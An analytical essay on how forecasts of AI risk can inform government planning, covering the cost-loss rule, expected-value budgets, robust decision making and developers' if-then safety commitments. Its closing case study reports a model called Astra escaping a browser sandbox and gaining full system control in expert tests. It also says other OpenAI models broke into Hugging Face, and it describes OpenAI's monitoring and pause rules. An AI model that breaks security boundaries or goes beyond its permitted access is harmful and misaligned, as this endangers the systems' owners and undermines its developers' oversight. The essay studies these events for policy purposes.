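A forecaster can correctly predict what a model can do but be wrong about what people will do with it. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were remarkably accurate about capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario who is likely to judge him favorably, lists a few misses, such as AI beating humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than in 2025 as he had predicted. It also notes that he had predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not appeared. Models could write propaganda by then, so his error was about harm rather than capability.

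Such errors happen because a model's ability to help cause harm is only one of the things an attack requires. Someone also has to want to cause the harm, get access to the model, obtain whatever else the attack requires and get past any defences. Benchmarks don't measure these steps. OpenAI's o3 beat virologists on a written test years before forecasters expected a model to, yet novices who used language models did no better in the laboratory than novices who did not.

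Too few forecasts of harm have resolved for anyone to know whether they are always too high. Even ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence that they are, because such a decade would have a 74% chance of happening if the risk were 3% a year and a 97% chance if it were 0.3%.

Some claims about safety are hard to grade. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, says nobody can grade the claim "the model was aligned" (meaning it had the goals its makers intended) until something goes badly wrong.

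### What months of debate failed to settle

In the Persuasion Tournament's best-known result, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to a summary on the partly machine-written Longterm Wiki. The participants had months to argue and were rewarded for persuading each other, but they disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

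FRI compared each participant's accuracy on the short-range questions that have resolved with their estimates of the long-range risks. The correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accurate forecasters were no more or less likely to be worried than inaccurate ones. Although superforecasters are chosen for their past accuracy, these results therefore don't support their lower estimates of risk over other participants' higher ones.

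More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. These questions will test forecasts made eight years ahead, but forecasts for 2100 cover a much longer period.

Some evidence about longer-range forecasts comes from politics. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, gathered in 1988 and 1997 and could not fully score until 2022. Specialists outperformed generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so expertise can evidently help over 25 years on some subjects. But the researchers had picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and there were earlier cases of countries building bombs or losing territory,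 while there are none of AI making a species extinct.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they examine the possible sources of such estimates and conclude that none is adequate.

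Insurers estimate a driver's risk of a crash inductively, from the records of many similar drivers. To do the same for AI, a forecaster would need a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to compare with AI. She could use the species that humans have wiped out or earlier technologies that people feared, but these would give her very different answers, and she couldn't tell from the data which class is right.

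Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid strike, even though none has occurred in recorded history, because they know roughly how many asteroids there are and what laws govern their orbits. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how companies, governments and attackers will act as it does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept long-range forecasts for purely physical systems, but AI risk depends on people's choices.

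The remaining basis for a forecast is subjective judgment. A forecaster's record is often a good reason to trust her judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record on frequent events doesn't transfer to a unique one, and that no amount of scoring can distinguish a forecaster who is right about tiny probabilities from one who exaggerates them tenfold. The tournament supports them here, since FRI could not tell from short-range accuracy whose extinction estimate to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that somebody's hunch is not such a reason, even when it is expressed as a precise number.

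Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, answered them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), arguing that putting probabilities even on rare or unprecedented events is useful and can help policy. Forecasters who write "a serious possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens, but they can't do so for long if they write "20%". This is a good defence of forecasts that will resolve soon, but a weaker defence of forecasts about 2100, because nobody will be able to hold the forecaster to account in time.

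Another reply is that uncertainty about the risk also weakens arguments against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that policies restricting AI development are unnecessary and likely to make the risk worse. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. But he agrees with their advice to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

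Their opening comparison also somewhat weakens their argument. They observe that governments must set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. That seems right, but there is no reference class for alien invasions and no theory of them. A government that ignores the possibility is relying on a subjective judgment that it is very unlikely. Officials have to make such judgments when they set budgets, whether or not anyone writes down a number.

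The objection is strongest against using 3% or 0.38% as an input to a calculation. It is much weaker against a forecast that a model will pass a certain test next year, because that forecast can draw on past cases and be checked on a known date. Narayanan and Kapoor's later position is also compatible with planning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, and they recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit damage and speed recovery from many kinds of failure. They also want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty. Someone could support stronger hospital networks on those grounds without having any view about extinction.

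### Which signals are robust

Sarma and colleagues offer a way to sort the evidence. They rate six signals that planners often hear about:

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the computing power used for training | High | More computing power doesn't guarantee more ability |
| Investment in AI | High | Markets can be irrational |
| The shift of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters may be a biased sample |
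| Scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computing power and data) | Medium | The pattern may break when methods change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | There is no track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Economists and AI researchers don't agree |

A "high" rating means that a signal is consistent and comes from independent sources, not that forecasts based on it have been accurate. The direction of AGI forecasts gets a high rating, but every particular date gets a low one, so an official may reasonably conclude that opinion has moved and still not know when to expect AGI.

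Two of the high ratings look generous even on those terms. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, which can lead them to the same errors. Surveys, prediction platforms and models of computing power may then all shift together because they draw on the same people, who have read the same essays. The companies that invest the most also make the boldest claims about AI, so their spending and their forecasts are hardly separate evidence. Growth in computing power more clearly deserves its rating, because outsiders can check it against chips and power stations.

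The report also discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, while RAND's researchers directed, reviewed and fact-checked the work. The researchers corrected false citations and overconfident claims in the drafts, and saw no sign of a consistent slant. But the report recommends that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and these three companies are among those organisations. The table is best used as a checklist of questions to ask about a forecast, because nobody has tested the ratings themselves.

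### Why a successful warning is hard to score

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast about AI may change what it predicts. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling became a target for the chip industry, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

A warning that prompts action can make a sound forecast look inaccurate. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an attack if the government does nothing and a 3% chance if it acts. A forecaster publishes 30%, the government acts and no attack comes. Her Brier score is 0.09. A colleague who had said 1% all along gets a better score, 0.0001, even though it would have been reckless for the government to rely on his forecast.

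She couldn't have fixed this by choosing a different number either. Suppose the government acts whenever the published forecast is 10% or higher, and that acting cuts the true chance from 30% to 3%. A forecast of 30% would be too high because the government would act, and a forecast of 3% would be too low because it wouldn't. Any other number would also be wrong, because the true chance is always either 3% or 30%.

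A forecaster can publish a pair of conditional forecasts, such as a 30% risk if the government doesn't act and 3% if it does, so that the government's decision doesn't make her forecast wrong. But only one of the two conditions will be met, and nobody can score the forecast for the other. If the government acts, nobody can check the forecast for inaction, so a forecaster could invent a frightening figure without being corrected.

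When precautions may have prevented a predicted attack, evaluators can still check part of the forecast. A warning about an attack usually includes a claim about ability, such as that models will soon find a certain kind of software flaw, and evaluators can check that claim even if defenders fix the flaws in time. They can also compare organisations that took the precaution with similar ones that didn't. A single catastrophe that would affect the whole world has no comparison group, so evaluators will be able to check only the claims about ability.

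### Forecasts that deserve weight in a plan

Short-range forecasts of measured abilities have earned the most trust. An official can use them to decide how soon a defence has to be ready, if she starts from the trend rather than the panel's median forecast. In the tournament, the trend did at least as well as the forecasters, and in 2026 AI advanced faster than both had indicated. She should therefore work out one deadline from the long-run pace and another from the faster recent pace, and ask anyone who expects a slowdown to explain why. This applies to METR's time horizons and to similar measurements of cyberattack skills by the UK's AI Security Institute.

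Forecasts of harm deserve less trust than forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and a planner should use them differently. They are weak mostly on the steps between what an AI can do and the harm that follows, so a forecast that sets out those steps is more useful to her than one that gives only a number. She can check some of the steps herself, for instance by asking how many laboratories would sell to a stranger.

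Planners shouldn't tie a budget to a particular year for AGI, because the forecasts change too much for a plan to keep up. The median on one forecasting platform has moved by almost four decades within six years. Forecasts have generally moved towards earlier dates, though, which is a reason to start slow projects sooner.

She has two estimates of the risk of extinction, 0.38% and 3%, and no evidence about which group to believe. She can check whether she would make the same decision under both estimates. If she would, the disagreement needn't delay her decision.

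## When a probability is high enough to act on

An official who has two estimates of a risk and can't tell which is better can still work out how high the probability must be for a measure to be worth its cost. For about a century, meteorologists have used a simple rule for this to help people decide whether to protect against bad weather.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a council can grit its roads tonight at a cost C. If it doesn't and ice forms, accidents and delays will cost L. Now take all the nights on which forecasters give ice the same probability, p. A council that grits on every one of them pays C each night. A council that never grits pays L on a share p of those nights and nothing on the others, which averages pL. Gritting is therefore the cheaper policy when C is less than pL, or:

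p > C/L

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, lists estimates of this ratio: 12.5% for winter gritting, about 3% for growers drying raisins, 2–5% for orchards and 1–12% for airlines deciding how much fuel to load. Given the same 5% forecast, a raisin grower should therefore protect the fruit, while a gritting crew should stay at home.

Few precautions remove the whole loss. If a measure removes only a share e of it, acting saves eL when the event happens, and the rule becomes:

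p > C/(eL)

In *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) reach the same result by splitting the loss into a part the user can prevent and a part she can't. The second part doesn't affect her decision, because she suffers it whether or not she acts. So an official should weigh the cost of a measure only against the damage it would prevent, not against all the damage an epidemic would do.

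The official needs the probability that the event will happen if she does nothing, over the same period that the measure covers. If she pays once for a defence that lasts ten years and the risk is 0.3% a year, she should use about 3%. The rule also assumes that forecasts are well calibrated. Weather services can correct theirs against past results. Zhu and colleagues explain that if an event happens only 40% of the time when half of a service's computer simulations predict it, the service can announce 40%. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have no such record, so an official can only try several probabilities and see whether her decision changes.

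### Two forecasters and one measure

Suppose a government could spend $2 billion on protecting hospital networks against AI-enabled cyberattacks. A successful attack would cost $200 billion, and the programme would prevent half of that. The threshold is:

$2 billion / (0.5 × $200 billion) = 2%

One forecaster puts the chance of an attack at 1% and another puts it at 6%. The programme would save $1 billion on average under the first forecast, which is less than it costs, and $6 billion under the second, which is more. The first forecaster should therefore advise the government against the programme, and the second should advise in favour of it.

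If the attack would cost $1,000 billion, the threshold falls to 0.4% and both forecasters should support the programme, although they disagree about the risk as much as before. The share of the loss that the programme prevents matters just as much:

| Loss from an attack | Share prevented | Threshold | Forecaster at 1% | Forecaster at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 50% | 2% | Don't act | Act |
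| $1,000 billion | 50% | 0.4% | Act | Act |
| $200 billion | 5% | 20% | Don't act | Don't act |
| $1,000 billion | 5% | 4% | Don't act | Act |

The official can use the table to decide what to investigate. If she is sure of the figures in the top row and gives each forecaster an even chance of being right, learning which one is right would be worth up to $500 million, because she would avoid wasting the money if the risk is only 1%. With the figures in the second row, learning this would be worth nothing, since she would act whichever forecaster is right. If she doesn't know which row describes her programme, she may do better to hire a hospital engineer than another forecaster.

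She can also use the rule to work out how effective the programme would have to be. For a $1,000 billion loss, it would have to prevent at least 20% of the damage if the risk is 1%, but only 3.3% if the risk is 6%. An engineer who can't say whether the programme would prevent 30% or 60% of the damage may still be quite sure that it would prevent more than 20%.

Some governments apply a cut-off to the probability alone. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, officials who compile Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leave out risks they judge less likely than one in 100,000 a year. This saves them from studying every imaginable disaster, but the cut-off ignores the cost of preparing. At that probability, a measure that prevented half of a $1 trillion loss would be worth $5 million a year, enough to pay for a small team and some exercises.

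### Where the rule breaks down

The rule minimises average cost over many similar decisions. A council grits its roads every winter, so its good and bad luck roughly cancel out. A government facing a possible one-off catastrophe can't rely on this averaging, so it may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as people do when they insure their houses. Richardson thinks most forecast users are risk-averse in this way, and shows that they should act at probabilities lower than C/L. A user can find her own threshold by asking at what probability she would be indifferent between paying for protection and taking the gamble.

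The two aims can lead to different policies. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. Forecasters should accept false alarms on 8% of the safe days if they want to minimize the average loss, but on 23% if they want to limit the loss in an exceptionally bad month. The second figure ignores how the public reacts to false alarms. The gap widens as the hazard becomes rarer, so officials have to choose between the two aims before they set a threshold.

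The threshold falls towards zero as the loss grows. If the attack on hospitals would cost $200 trillion, the $2 billion programme would be worth buying at a probability of 0.002%. Some philosophers count a far larger loss by including everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this reasoning "overshoots" because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, if that made extinction even slightly less likely. They think no democratic government could keep such a policy going, so they count only what present citizens would pay to lower their own risk of death. This keeps the loss finite, but it makes the threshold depend on a political choice about whose interests to count.

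**Unknown effectiveness.** Engineers can test how much salt clears a road, but nobody has tested how far a licensing law would reduce the chance of losing control of an AI system. Estimates of the law's effectiveness, e, could easily differ by a factor of ten, and the threshold would then differ by the same factor. Asking for a minimum effectiveness instead of an exact figure helps only when the minimum is low enough for people to agree that the measure meets it.

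**Irreversible measures.** The rule compares acting now with never acting, but an official can often wait. Suppose she puts the risk to hospitals at 3%, and in a year she will learn whether it is really 6% or zero, with an even chance of each. With the $200 billion loss, the threshold is still 2%, so she should act under the rule, for an average net benefit of $1 billion. If a tenth of the danger falls within the first year, waiting and then spending only if the risk is 6% would bring $1.7 billion. But if she could cancel the programme after a year and recover $1.6 billion of its cost, acting now would bring $1.8 billion, so she should start at once. She should therefore require stronger evidence for steps she can't undo, such as selling a public laboratory, than for steps she can.

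**Measures that create risks of their own.** Strict controls on open-weight models might keep a dangerous model from attackers but also deprive hospitals of tools for finding their own security weaknesses. An official who acts on small probabilities of catastrophe also has to count the small probabilities of catastrophe that her measure creates. She adds the expected damage, D, to the cost, and the rule becomes p > (C + D)/(eL). If the $2 billion programme carried a 0.5% chance of causing a separate $200 billion loss, D would be $1 billion and the threshold would rise from 2% to 3%.

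### Budgets built on expected value

Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of reasoning to the US government. They price a list of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and ask whether the whole list is worth its cost to Americans. They take their estimates of the risks over the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the decades, these give a 1.85% chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. The calculation then runs as follows:

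1. The measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. They would lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, this would save at least 181,500 American lives on average.
4. US agencies already put a value on saving lives when they assess safety rules. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million a life, the saving is worth $1.27 trillion.
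5. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today, well above the cost.

They chose these inputs to be cautious. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. The benefits would be more than 20 times the cost with that reduction, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate.

This argument depends mostly on the second step. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They admit they can't fully defend this judgement in the space they have. On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, a thirtieth of the 1.85%. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, it would have to remove a third of the risk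 to break even.

At most $10 billion of the programme's roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for defences against pandemics. Those defences have a simpler justification. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics as bad have happened about once a century, so lowering the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year. A reader who rejects every forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe could still accept that calculation. No such record supports the $10 billion for AI, but on the same cautious figures it would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by only about one in 65,000 to pay for itself.

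Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best total budget instead of pricing a list. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output (GDP) in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than GDP per head. He then builds a model in which society chooses how much to spend each year before a single moment of danger, and each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. These are his main assumptions:

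| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline values, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The budget falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money could remove only a fifth of the risk. These figures don't count future generations, and giving them even a modest weight raises the baseline budget to 29.5%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the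 runs and zero in a third of them.

Those zeros come from the cost-loss rule applied to the first dollar. In an approximation that Jones gives, spending is worthwhile only if:

ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the expected value of the lives that money could save, as a fraction of a year's GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so it passes easily. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, W is ten times smaller, the product falls to 0.3, and the best budget is zero.

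The disagreement between experts and superforecasters about extinction can therefore determine whether large-scale spending is justified. If the risk falls evenly across the years to 2100, which neither group claimed, the experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% per decade and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.05%. With Jones's other baseline values, the experts' figure gives a product of about 1.2, and his full equation yields a budget of roughly 5% of GDP. The superforecasters' figure gives a product of 0.15 and a budget of zero.

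The weakest input is ξ, for which Jones has no data. He assumes it could be almost anything, and an average over so wide a range isn't evidence that laboratories and agencies could use the money. His 8.1% comes to about $2.3 trillion a year for the United States, while Shulman and Thornley could find no more than $10 billion of AI work to fund over a decade. The first figure is what safety would be worth at an assumed price, and the second is the cost of projects that somebody has proposed. Jones also takes the development of AI as given, so his model can't show whether slowing it down would be cheaper than spending. He cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman suggesting that a delay can be best when a technology's harms are irreversible. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give the exact right number. His work is better evidence that the right budget could be large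 than that it is any particular figure, including 8%.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

All these calculations need a probability. When experts can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them, a situation called deep uncertainty, planners can instead look for a measure that does tolerably well whichever forecast turns out to be right. In one method, robust decision making, analysts describe many possible futures, test each measure in all of them, find the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. They repeat the exercise when new evidence comes in. Mengesha and colleagues note that American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already plan this way, and contrast it with the "predict-then-act" habit of ranking risks and preparing for the top few.

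One way to compare the measures is by regret, which is how much worse a measure turns out in a given future than the best choice for that future would have been. The invented figures below show the total cost of three policies in billions of dollars, including any damage, with the regret in brackets:

| Policy | AI causes little harm | Serious attacks | Catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
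| Wait and see | 0 (0) | 200 (130) | 1,000 (750) | 750 |
| Testing and response teams | 10 (10) | 70 (0) | 400 (150) | 150 |
| Strict limits on AI development | 200 (200) | 220 (150) | 250 (0) | 200 |

Waiting is best if AI causes little harm, and strict limits are best in a catastrophe. In their worst case, the teams fall less far short of the best option than the other choices do in theirs. A planner who wants to avoid a very bad mistake would therefore choose the teams, and she can do so without probabilities.

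She can also check how far the choice depends on the forecasts. If she leaves out the middle column for simplicity, the teams have the lowest expected cost at any probability of catastrophe between about 1.6% and 56%. Two forecasters who put that probability at 2% and 50% would therefore recommend the same policy despite their disagreement.

The method still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the futures, and an extreme one can dominate the result. If all the damage in the catastrophe column were ten times larger, the teams would cost $3,910 billion there and strict limits $700 billion. The largest regret for the teams would be $3,210 billion, and strict limits would be the better choice by this method, however unlikely the catastrophe. This is the problem of unbounded losses in a different form. Somebody can also easily make a favoured policy look robust by leaving out the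 future in which it fails, so the list of futures deserves as much scrutiny as a forecast.

A planner can use other rules with the same table. Mengesha and colleagues describe five, including "no-regret", which favours measures that help in many futures without backfiring, and a form of insurance that covers only the worst futures. In their pilot ratings of what governments can do in an AI crisis, most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking. If that result holds, a government could start preparing before its ministers agree on how much risk to accept. But the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues describe the ranking as tentative.

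### Whether under-preparing costs more

People who want governments to plan for early AGI often argue that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous models without safeguards and governments may improvise bad rules. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will merely have acquired testing laboratories, skilled staff and monitoring systems earlier than it needed them, and these would be useful anyway.

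But money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones, and early regulation can also do harm. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules and start-ups often can't, and barriers to open-source development could leave a few companies with most of the power. Researchers may drop useful projects, and nobody can count the inventions that were never made. These losses are spread over many people and years, so officials are likely to give them too little weight compared with a vivid catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument for acting can justify almost any spending on safety if pushed far enough.

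Both sides are persuasive partly because they have different measures in mind. The case for preparing early is about laboratories and staff, which are cheap and which a government can put to other uses. The case against is mostly about regulation, which may be expensive and hard to repurpose. Under the cost-loss rule, preparing too little is a worse mistake than preparing too much when C and D are small compared with eL, and an official has to show that for each measure separately. Sarma and colleagues do this in one case, recommending that security agencies plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines because being caught out by a dangerous ability would be much worse than building facilities to test for it too soon. They don't extend the argument to every safety rule.

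The argument is also weaker for slow projects, which prevent nothing until they are finished. If there is a 30% chance that attackers will strike before the hospitals' $2 billion programme is ready, the programme prevents 35% of the expected loss instead of 50%, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 2.9%. The shorter the timeline, the more an official should favour measures she can finish quickly.

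### Which measures depend on a timeline

Sarma and colleagues recommend sorting policies by whether they make sense only if advanced AI arrives at a particular time. With the pandemic defences from Shulman and Thornley added, the main ones sort like this:

| Measure | Timeline it depends on | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can test AI models and track trends | None | Now |
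| Forums for international coordination | None | Now |
| Defences against pandemics of any origin | None | Now, since natural pandemics justify them |
| Research funding, training and computing infrastructure | None | Now, and steadily, because stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Short | When models show dangerous abilities |
| Leaving help for displaced workers until jobs disappear | Long | Pay out when losses appear, but build the system now |

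Even if a measure's value doesn't depend on when a risk arrives, it may depend on how likely the risk is to arrive at all. Government experts in AI testing are useful whether dangerous models arrive in 2028 or 2045, but much less useful if such models never arrive. The pandemic defences would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a virus. An official with sceptical colleagues can start with measures of that kind, since she doesn't have to persuade them about AI to get the measures approved.

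The fourth row is more debatable. Sarma and colleagues write largely for the US government and take American leadership in AI as a goal, so they treat support for AI research as sensible on any timeline. Someone who thinks this support would bring dangerous models sooner would count that as harm caused by the measure itself, and might reject the measure on every timeline.

The last row shows why sorting a whole policy into one group can mislead. Job losses are visible, so a government can wait for them before it pays for retraining. But it has to start preparing before they appear, because passing the laws, finding the money and setting up the courses takes years, and the losses would come faster than that if AI replaced many kinds of office work at once.

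An official can split other expensive measures in the same way. She might spend $50 million this year on drafting the law, choosing the suppliers and running a trial in a few hospitals, and hold back the remaining $1.95 billion. The first stage is worth funding at a much lower probability than the whole programme, provided it shortens the second. She would also have to agree with the treasury in advance what evidence would justify spending the rest, or they will have the same argument again with less time to resolve it.

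## Triggers agreed in advance

Relief agencies also have to agree on what evidence should lead them to release money, and some now do this before the flood or drought season starts.

### Anticipatory action

Relief agencies have traditionally raised money after a disaster strikes. By the time they have it, the damage has grown and the aid is often too little, according to *AI for Early Warning Systems and Anticipatory Action*, a panel summary from Columbia University's National Center for Disaster Preparedness. In anticipatory action, an agency spends the money when a forecast crosses a trigger. Under the UN's definition, everyone must agree on the trigger, the activities and the funding beforehand.

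A plan for a river that floods might contain four parts:

- A forecast threshold, such as a 50% chance that the river will pass a certain height within seven days. Google's Flood Hub already forecasts rivers up to seven days ahead in 80 countries.
- A written protocol that names who reads the forecast, who declares the threshold crossed and what each agency then does, such as sending cash to families in listed villages.
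- Money set aside for this purpose, so that nobody has to appeal to donors first.
- A deadline for releasing it. If payments take two days to arrive and families need three days to move their animals and store food, a seven-day forecast leaves the agency two days.

The protocol also has to name a forecaster whose warnings people will follow. Isaac Obai of the World Food Programme told the Columbia panel that nobody can put AI forecasts to use without the national weather services. Some governments let Google send flood alerts directly to the public, while others insist on issuing every alert themselves.

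The hardest part to set is the threshold. With a low one, the agency will often pay for floods that don't come, and with a high one it will miss floods that do. Suppose it checks three thresholds against 40 years of past forecasts, during which the river flooded ten times (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Floods caught | Floods missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 1 | 6 |
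| 50% | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 70% | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Each payout costs $1 million. If it prevents $2 million of losses when a flood comes, the 50% threshold saves the most, a net $4 million over the 40 years compared with $3 million for either of the others. If it prevents $4 million, the 30% threshold is best, because under the cost-loss rule a more effective measure is worth taking at a lower probability. The agency can also use two thresholds, updating its lists and moving supplies at 30% and paying families at 50%.

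Planners for AI emergencies can copy the protocol, the funding and the deadline, but not the table of thresholds, because they don't have 40 years of forecasts and disasters to check thresholds against. They will have to set thresholds by judgement and expect to get some of them wrong.

### If-then commitments

In AI, the trigger is usually something a model can do, not a probability. The writer Holden Karnofsky uses the term "if-then commitments" for promises that specified safeguards will be in place if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. People who disagree by decades about when that ability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

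OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built safety policies around such commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability in this way only if the ability can be measured and OpenAI can describe how it might lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold would make existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI promises safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

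OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. It sets the scores that count as warnings in advance, and may follow the tests with longer investigations by experts. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to make it do more.

Commitments of this kind still need forecasts, because safeguards take time to build and need to be ready when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI therefore promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross one. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also asks developers who sign it to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample policy that any developer can adapt, and it draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter.

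An estimate of when a model will cross a threshold is most useful as a range. Suppose a developer estimates a 20% chance that a model will cross a threshold within six months, and the safeguards take six months to build. Even if work starts today, the safeguards have a 20% chance of being late. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on tests of AI ability, so a developer that plans around its median date will probably start too late.

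### OpenAI's decision about Astra

OpenAI first had to apply a Critical threshold in August 2026, to a model called GPT-6 Astra. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

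| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused some internal work on it |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned training run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

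OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

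In its framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards then had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development and after release.

OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the day after the company decided it couldn't rule that level out, reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. When the monitoring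 system reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

The threshold doesn't account for all of OpenAI's precautions. The company had begun tightening its controls in July, after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* links the two-week training pause to that break-in. The stoppages of 7 August are better evidence that the threshold changed what OpenAI did.

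Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt further development depends on how one reads it, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified its own standards. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls, and the company restarted a large training run for future versions four days before declaring Astra Critical. A strict reader would call that further development. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet declared the model Critical, and that the safeguards existed by the time it did.

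Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The threshold definition refers to "many" critical systems, but the detailed examples OpenAI published come from browser software and an operating system. These may be a fair sample of what OpenAI saw, but outsiders can't check.

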